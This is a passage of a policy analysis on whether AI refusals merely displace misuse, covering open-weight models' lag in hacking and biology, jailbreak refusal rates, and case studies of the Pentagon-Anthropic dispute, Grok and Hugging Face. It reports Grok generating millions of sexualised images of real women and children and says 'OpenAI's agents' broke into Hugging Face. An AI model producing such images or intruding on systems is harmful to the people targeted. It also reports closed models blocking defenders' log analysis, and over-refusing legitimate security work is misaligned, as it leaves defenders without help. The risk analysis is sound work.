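| Date of measurement | Kind of test | Open-weight model | Lag |
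|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hacking | Models released January–September | 6–10 months |
| July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| October 2026 | Index of cybersecurity ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

Developers may be causing part of the capability gap on purpose. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A refused hacker who picks a substitute from a general ranking may therefore find it worse at writing exploits than its rank suggests.

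### The closed models' lead in December

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder than The Last Ones because it has stronger security and its builders did not plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 runs that finished, though it took nearly three times as long. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

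AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to break into.

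AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only three OpenAI models, so it gives no direct result for an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 would very probably have failed to solve the cyber range, because it scores slightly below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar jump on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra on hard challenges, and from 14% to 63% on easy ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. A user who was denied Astra's help and turned to a model like Sol would lose a great deal of capability, even though the two models come from the same company and are close in age.

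### Turning months into capability

The practical effect of a lag depends on how fast the closed models are improving. AISI tracks the length of hacking task that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the conditions: a model had to succeed 80% of the time and use no more than 2.5 million tokens.

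If task length doubles every T months, a model L months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(L/T). With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a four-month lag gives a factor of 1.8 and a seven-month lag a factor of 2.8. So if the best closed model could do a ten-hour task, the open-weight model could do one of about five and a half hours with a four-month lag, or about three and a half hours with a seven-month lag.

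AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and later revised it to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not yet say whether they marked the start of a new, faster one. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models against ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus required a 50% success rate, a lower bar than AISI's.

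The table shows how many times shorter the open-weight model's tasks would be. The last row illustrates what a further acceleration would mean.

| Doubling time | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 5.7 months | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 months | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, Epoch AI's October lag of six to seven months amounts to a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The true factor is probably higher, because the models released after February exceeded that trend.

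A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller loss for the refused user. At a constant doubling time of 4.7 months, the lag of 6 to 10 months AISI found in 2025 corresponds to a factor of 2.4 to 4.4, and the lag of 4 to 7 months it found in July 2026 corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. But if the doubling time has since fallen to 3.5 months, a lag of 6 to 7 months gives a factor of 3.3 to 4.0, about the same loss as in 2025.

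None of these factors directly measures relative harm. Someone planning an intrusion that takes eight hours of continuous work would fail completely with a model that can manage only four, unless they could split the work in two and check the first half before starting the second. A professional can do that, but a novice often can't tell whether the first half worked, so the same lag probably sets the novice back more.

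### What the delay is good for

Refusing someone a frontier capability mostly delays them, because open-weight models have so far kept catching up. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model should match the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, in May or June 2027. That date is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October, GLM-5.3 had come close to GPT-5.5, at least on Epoch AI's index.

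A six-month delay would spare people six months of attacks even if defenders did nothing, and it would help more if defenders used the time to fix flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would let attackers exploit 1,000 existing flaws, and that defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. After six months, about 530 would be left. The refusals would then have permanently prevented attacks on nearly half of the flaws and postponed attacks on the rest.

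The Zero Energy result prompted NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice that IT teams expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

An experiment by Epoch AI shows why hours matter. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before the updated program reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that the model built webpages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. It did this offline, in a controlled setting, without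 human input. The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome, though they think a stronger model or better prompting might succeed.

A delay helps much less if defenders use it to find flaws and then take weeks to deliver the fixes. The experiment also shows that the lag is a limited measure. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind, but it was good enough to attack a browser with more than 200 million users. A refusal by Anthropic or OpenAI would have done little to prevent that attack.

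Defenders also need good models during the delay. Closed providers can give them early access through vetted programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak, but some defenders rely on open weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach of its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If that is right, six months may be plenty of time for a browser maker but far too little for a hospital.

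### Biology: what novices gain

Lags in hacking aren't a reliable guide to biology, and AISI cautions against applying its results to other fields. Researchers have instead studied biology with uplift trials, which compare people who can use an AI model with people who can't.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a comparison in which people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery (producing live virus from genetic material). Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet.

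The odds ratio of 4.7 compares the odds of success in the two groups, not the number of people who succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the result would imply about 54% for the AI group. If 5% had, it would imply about 20%.

Laboratory instructions are easier to write than to follow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a laboratory, where 153 novices attempted tasks between June and August 2025 that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. The core workflow was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference of one person.

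The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical one about 1.4-fold. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made no difference or more than doubled the rate.

Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology tasks done at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. Around 90% of those with models reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests that they lost little to refusals.

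The trials suggest that AI helped novices a lot with written tasks but much less with laboratory work, which also requires manual skill. But the models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at helping a beginner work through a failed experiment, so the laboratory trial probably understates what a novice would lose today by going without AI.

It also doesn't measure what a novice would lose by switching models. Suppose 20% of novices succeed with the best closed model, 16% with an open-weight model and 10% with the internet alone. A trial comparing only the closed model with the internet alone would find that AI doubles the success rate. But a refused novice who downloads the open-weight model loses only four percentage points, and the relative harm is 0.8 rather than 0.5. A trial that included a group with an open-weight model could measure this loss directly.

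### Biology and open weights

OpenAI came closer to the right comparison in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, though it tested models and not people. Its researchers retrained the model as a well-equipped attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking contests. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was not much more capable than the best open-weight models already available, though it may have been slightly better at biology.

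That result supported releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, but it can't support a similar judgement about the far more capable open-weight models of late 2026, or about the marginal risk of refusing less on an even more capable closed model.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added stronger safeguards to new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. Open-weight models were then less than a year behind in general ability, so by December 2026 the best of them have almost certainly overtaken those 2025 models on that measure. They come without the monitoring that the three companies thought necessary.

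Open-weight models may be further behind the leading models in biology than they are in general, because a developer can leave hazardous biology out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly than training the knowledge out afterwards, which people have reversed by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. A model trained on well-filtered data could be three months behind in general and much further behind in virology. But if even one developer failed to filter its data well, everyone would have a substitute.

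A delay also does less for defenders in biology than in computing. A company can patch its servers in an afternoon, whereas developing a vaccine or getting laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA takes much longer than six months. The main benefit of the delay is that fewer people have the help during those months.

### Does open-weight progress make restriction pointless?

Uren argued in June 2026 that it does, at least for hacking. He thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Claude Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. In his view, they should focus on better security because they can't keep dangerous models from bad actors.

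For routine hacking, the later evidence mostly supports Uren. A month after he wrote, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks and beat it on narrow tasks. Opus 4.5 was one of the two models used in the breaches at 14 companies. So if Anthropic had banned that attacker in the summer of 2026, the attacker could have downloaded a model about as capable as the one he had lost. The attacks with cheap open models that Britain's cyber agency described in November also support Uren's view.

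The evidence Uren had in June supported a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. An independent evaluation had found the open-weight Kimi 2.5 competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren also concedes that attackers can't simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, and that experts gain the most from these models.

Uren's argument is weakest for the newest capabilities. In April, the best closed model could for the first time break through a small, weakly defended network. By November, two closed models could break into a hardened network, and no open-weight model was close to them on Epoch AI's index. Having to wait half a year for that ability is a real loss to an attacker, and it gives defenders time to do much of what Uren wants them to do.

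Refusals barely slowed that attacker down, but newer models refuse more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeded independently at those rates, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once 99% of the time with Sol and 59% of the time with Astra. However, each failed attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

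Most people also can't yet run the best open-weight models on their own computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than 40 times what a laptop with 32 gigabytes has. Someone without such hardware can rent it or use a hosted copy, and hosting is cheap. AISI estimated that a full run of GLM-5.2 on one of its ranges would cost about $46. But the company hosting the model can also refuse to serve them.

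## Cases in which one AI provider refused and another served

Three public cases from 2026 give some idea of how quickly different users find a substitute when they reach an AI provider's limits, and how much they lose by switching. Tests of models can't show what people do after a refusal. The cases involved the US military, people making sexualised images on X, and a company under cyberattack. None was a controlled experiment.

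### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", a condition that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon extended to all its AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out these facts, which neither side disputes.

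Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The court found this fear baseless, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has deployed it. Michael also complained that Anthropic expected the military to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the commanders' objection is understandable.

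On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department "had many other vendors to choose from", none of which had raised such concerns. Here the customer was making the displacement argument. But at the same meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He would have had little reason to compel Anthropic if its rivals' models were just as good, though he may have meant the threat only as pressure.

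The two sides also disagreed about what counts as surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites reporting that the main dispute was over commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise that the Department would not use Claude on commercial data. Michael replied that being unable to use publicly available information would hurt military readiness. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys phone location data in bulk and believes it needs no warrant. So at least some of what Anthropic refused was an existing practice that the government considers lawful.

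Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract. The company could not see the military's prompts or enforce the policy technically, so a department willing to break the contract could have used Claude for either prohibited purpose, and Anthropic might never have found out.

### What other companies accepted

On 27 February Hegseth declared the talks with Anthropic over, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. According to the district court, Michael and Anthropic kept exchanging draft terms by email until 4 March, but they never reached a deal. Google signed a deal in April.

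| Company | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it wanted) | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only, under its existing arrangement |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Contract, its own safety filters, cloud-only service, cleared staff |
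| Google | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | The same wording | No veto over lawful decisions, and a duty to help adjust filters on request |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that this arrangement protects the public better than Anthropic's original contract did. OpenAI runs the model on its own cloud service, so it can check how the military uses the model, and the military can't install it on a weapon. These are advantages over a written promise that the supplier cannot check.

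However, the contract also allows "all lawful purposes". Transformer quotes the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman, who asks which clause would prevail if OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful use. The answer depends on unpublished contract language. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that OpenAI's limits would hold.

Google's terms are looser. The Next Web reports that they permit "any lawful government purpose", and the wording on surveillance and weapons describes what the system is "not intended for". According to 9to5Google, Google must also help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

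### Supplier, terms and uses

The refusal changed who supplied the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, among the companies that had agreements to deploy their AI on classified networks by 1 May, nine weeks after Hegseth declared the talks over.

The Department took longer to replace Claude than to sign contracts with other companies. It gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that the Department was still using Anthropic's models in late April, while the two fought in court. That month the NSA, which is part of the Department, reportedly began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. The government evidently didn't think the other companies' models could replace everything Anthropic offered.

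Anthropic's refusal may also have improved OpenAI's terms. On 2 March, three days after announcing its deal, OpenAI added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. This had reportedly been the main sticking point in Anthropic's talks, and critics had attacked OpenAI's first version over the weekend for not covering it. Without Anthropic's public refusal, fewer people would have read the contract. But the new clause covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, which leaves room for argument. OpenAI also asked the Department to offer its terms to every AI company, but Google's later terms were weaker.

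Nobody outside the government can tell whether the refusal changed any use. Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) states that the Department of Defense has released no meaningful information about contractual safeguards or how it uses these tools. OpenAI says the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, Anthropic's refusal had little to prevent, at least under the Department's definition of surveillance. If the Department did have such plans, the outcome depends on whether OpenAI's filters and Google's wording would stop them. Relative harm could be anywhere between zero and one, and possibly above one if a new supplier's model is less reliable in a weapon.

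In 2018 Google let its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, lapse after about 4,000 employees signed a petition. This didn't stop the project. Tom's Hardware reports that Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme. In 2026 Google itself agreed to supply AI for classified military work.

### The price of a public refusal

The government chose another supplier and also restricted Anthropic's business. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Anthropic feared that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

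Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though the Department remained free to buy AI elsewhere. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

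On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

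Glover noted that a refusal can encourage others to refuse, but a competitor that saw how Anthropic was treated had a strong reason to sign. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar action.

A quiet refusal may be safer. Google cited a lack of resources when it withdrew from a $100 million drone-swarm programme, but Tom's Hardware reports that internal records showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review. However, a quiet refusal gives the public no reason to examine the next company's contract.

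### Grok's images of real people

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X where users can ask it to alter pictures. On 31 December 2025 Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Grok produced more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to a news article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

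Those totals include harmless pictures. The Decoder cites a New York Times estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images, and estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images of adults and children, including about 23,000 that probably showed children.

AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* found that simple, direct requests worked, and that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok were replies to other people's posts. Someone could reply to a woman's photograph with a one-sentence request, and the altered version would appear in public.

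This case tests displacement in reverse, because it shows what happened when a very convenient service granted the requests. The 14-fold rise in nine days, which started with a joke by the platform's owner, looks much more like new demand for such images than like people switching from other tools. Many of these users probably wouldn't have searched for a specialist tool, installed it and uploaded a stranger's photograph. So a refusal by Grok would probably have prevented a large share of the images, even though determined users could have found other tools.

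A substitute would also have done less harm in many cases. An image made on a home computer can be just as degrading, but it doesn't automatically appear under the victim's post, where her friends and colleagues can see it.

X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. If new subscriptions had restored a quarter of the lost images, it would have fallen by less than 60%. The percentages don't show which case is closer to what happened, since verified users' share would approach 100% in both. They also don't show how many people who didn't subscribe went to another service.

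AI Forensics objects that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. xAI also announced limits on images of real people in revealing clothes. In a statement quoted by DW, it said the limits covered all users, including subscribers, and that it would block such images wherever they were illegal. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) records that Reuters could still get Grok to make such images in early February, so some users may not have needed to go elsewhere. The counts of millions cover the surge itself, so they don't measure how much the restrictions reduced it.

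### Hugging Face and the blocked defenders

Refusals also send honest users to other providers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the timeline of the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, list the stolen passwords and keys, and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyze the log of the attack with leading closed models. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days.

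They seem to have lost little by switching, and the substitute may have been the better choice for this task from the start. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking, but sorting a log is easier than breaking into a network. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials inside the company, which a closed service would not have done.

Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it wasted on blocked requests, or whether a closed model would have found anything that GLM-5.2 missed. It also doesn't name the models that refused. Its account refers to several, while Fortune (2026) mentions one model from a leading US company, so it's unclear how many providers refused.

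Most victims of an attack would have a harder time than Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models as its business and had the staff and hardware to run a large one at short notice. A hospital whose systems are failing probably has neither. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. A closed provider's programme for vetted security customers could also help, but only if the defender has joined in time.

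The displacement formula counts only the harm that refusals prevent, so the harm caused by refusing defenders must be counted separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard turns away ten attackers who would each do 20 units of harm and 90 defenders who would each prevent two units. If everyone switches to a substitute that is 30% less effective, the refusals prevent 60 units of harm and cause 54. If the defenders instead lose 40% of their effectiveness because they are less prepared, the refusals cause 72 units of harm, more than they prevent. Recognising and serving even half of the defenders would halve the harm that the refusals cause.

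Hugging Face stresses that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. But the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, considers the blocked requests a more important lesson for security chiefs than the break-in.

### Who finds a substitute

| | US military | People making images with Grok | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider withheld | Permission for two uses | Free image generation, then some images of real people | Analysis of attack logs |
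| Substitute | OpenAI, then Google and others | Paid access to Grok; movement elsewhere unclear | GLM-5.2 on its own machines |
| Speed | First deal within hours, eight companies in nine weeks | Unclear | During the same investigation |
| Probable loss | Some capability and a costly changeover | Large for those who relied on convenience | Small |
| Main unknown | Whether any use changed | How many images the restrictions prevented | Time lost to refusals |

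The military found a new supplier quickly because companies compete for its business. Anthropic refused publicly, so every competitor knew that a valuable contract was available. Competitors don't seek the business of a fraudster whose account a provider has banned. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how easily criminals find substitutes, though it may be good evidence of what happens when a government wants something that one company won't sell.

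The people using Grok had no budget or staff, and perhaps often no plan beyond the post in front of them. A single provider's decision can matter a great deal for users like these, especially when the provider also owns the platform where the harm takes place. It would matter less for a stalker with one victim in mind, who has more reason to try other providers.

A skilled criminal with similar hardware could run GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did, so the same refusal would barely delay them. Refusing to read attack logs is therefore a weak safeguard against professionals, who are the users most worth stopping.

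White House adviser David Sacks drew the broader conclusion that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He has a good case for the analysis of attack logs. But a model can perform a task and still do it less well than another, as GLM-5.2's lag in hacking shows. Sacks also assumes that refused users will switch to a Chinese model. Hugging Face did so during an emergency, but many of the people who asked Grok to undress a stranger probably wouldn't have made the effort.

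## Evidence from crime prevention and closed illicit services

Criminologists have tested for decades whether blocked offenders go elsewhere. They have found that many don't, though some do, at least when it means travelling to another neighbourhood. Moving is easier online, where a rival service may be a few clicks away. When police closed websites that sold cyberattacks, attacks worldwide usually fell by a fifth to two-fifths, then recovered within about three months.

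### How criminologists measure displacement

Suppose the police add patrols in one neighbourhood (the treated area). Researchers compare crime there with crime in the streets around it (the surrounding area), where displaced offenders would most likely go. They also need a control area that resembles the other two but is too far away for the patrols to affect.

In an invented example, burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area, rise from 100 to 105 in the surrounding area and fall from 200 to 180 in the control area. Burglary in the control area fell by 10%, so without the patrols we would expect 90 burglaries in each of the other two areas. The treated area had 30 fewer than expected and the surrounding area had 15 more. Half of the 30 blocked burglaries therefore moved to the surrounding area, and the patrols prevented the other 15. In the displacement formula, that half is the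 share of refused harm that happens anyway.

A measure can also reduce crime in nearby places it did not target, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, looked for both displacement and diffusion in research on police operations. One explanation for diffusion is that offenders don't know where the patrols stop, so they avoid a wider area. A person refused by one chatbot might similarly assume that others will refuse, but that is a guess.

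This method misses offenders who travel beyond the surrounding area or switch to a different crime. It is harder to apply to AI, because a refused user can turn to any other service in the world or run a model on their own laptop. A provider that counts misuse only on its own service measures the equivalent of the treated area alone, so it cannot detect misuse that has moved elsewhere.

### What 102 evaluations found

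In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a specific crime harder or riskier to commit instead of trying to reform the offender. They found 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement and drew 574 observations from them. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime the measure achieved.

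The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using these percentages only as a general guide. Two reviewers independently judged whether each observation was consistent with displacement or diffusion. The 26% is a share of observations, not of crimes, and an observation counts the same whether two burglaries moved or 200. The average evaluation supplied between five and six observations.

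Later research mostly agrees. Criminologists who examined 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas also found that displacement was uncommon.

Most of this evidence concerns physical places, where offenders who move have to travel and operate in a less familiar area. A refused AI user can open another website in seconds, so displacement is probably more common among AI users than these reviews suggest.

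### The British gas case

The overall suicide rate in England and Wales fell by about 30% as the gas supplied to homes became much less poisonous during the 1960s and 1970s, even though other methods were always available. Suicides by gas fell almost to zero, and the rate for all other methods did not rise correspondingly. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell markedly among both sexes and all age groups between 1960 and 1971, in Scotland as well as in England and Wales.

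Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, applied this to crime. If removing one convenient method lowered the total number of suicides, opportunity must affect whether an act happens at all, as well as how and where. And if people rarely switch methods even for something as serious as suicide, offenders may often not switch either.

The argument is strongest for acts that depend on a passing state of mind, such as suicide, because the crisis may pass before the person finds another method. It is weaker for fraud, where the motive lasts.

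The fall also seemed smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that other forms of suicide were increasing there at the same time for unrelated reasons, which hid the benefit. They may be right, but a coincidental rise in other methods looks the same as displacement in the totals. The figures for England and Wales are more convincing because they need no such explanation.

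### Attack-for-hire websites

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are young people trying to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Booters sell much the same service, so a customer who finds another one loses little.

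*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how the number of attacks changed after police and others acted against booters. The researchers counted attacks using decoy machines that attackers try to enlist, so the counts include attacks by customers who had moved to a rival booter. They used the season and the long-term trend to estimate how many attacks to expect, and compared this with the actual number. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods and four datasets to study a larger campaign that began in December 2022.

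The last column below is the size of each fall multiplied by its duration, a rough estimate of how many normal weeks' worth of attacks each action prevented.

| Action | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
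| FBI seizes 15 web domains and arrests three operators | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 domains | December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most | 1.2–2.4 |
| Police seize 13 domains | May 2023 | Not significant | – | – |

Vu and colleagues treat the December 2022 result as an upper bound, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway.

Closing the largest booter alone reduced attacks much less than closing many at once. It also led to retaliation against the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, and attacks on the country more than doubled for four weeks. After the FBI's action in 2018, one surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market. Some smaller rivals also gained customers, but a small booter can stop working when too many new users arrive, so the remaining services may not have room for everyone.

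HackForums removed the place where customers found and compared booters, and attacks fell by 30% for three months even though it took no booter offline. Other events that autumn may have contributed, including the arrest of two men accused of running a large booter called vDOS. A change in how customers could pay also had a large effect. Collier and colleagues cite research on vDOS showing that only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Some of the other 89% may have gone to a different booter, though, and vDOS probably remained profitable.

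The December 2022 campaign shows that tracking only the closed services can be misleading. Police closed 48 booters, and 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The revived sites got 80–90% fewer visits than before, but attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks, perhaps because new booters took over the customers. An AI provider could likewise mistake a low number of returning users for a drop in overall misuse.

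All 11 booters that police closed in May 2023 returned. Nine had been through the earlier closure, and they set up new addresses faster this time. Vu and colleagues suggest that closures may drive out only the less committed operators. The remaining customers also seem to have been more committed, since traffic to the revived sites recovered within two weeks.

Warnings may deter people who haven't started offending. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters, which carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones kept rising. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but later ones elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. A chatbot's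 refusal might similarly discourage a teenager who didn't know that an attack was a crime, but a professional would already know.

### Rhadamanthys and its rivals

Rhadamanthys is an infostealer, malware that copies passwords and financial details from infected computers. Its developer rented it to other criminals for $300 to $500 a month, according to Proofpoint's *Operation Endgame Quakes Rhadamanthys* (2025). These customers make money from stolen data, so they have more reason to replace a lost tool than a bored gamer does.

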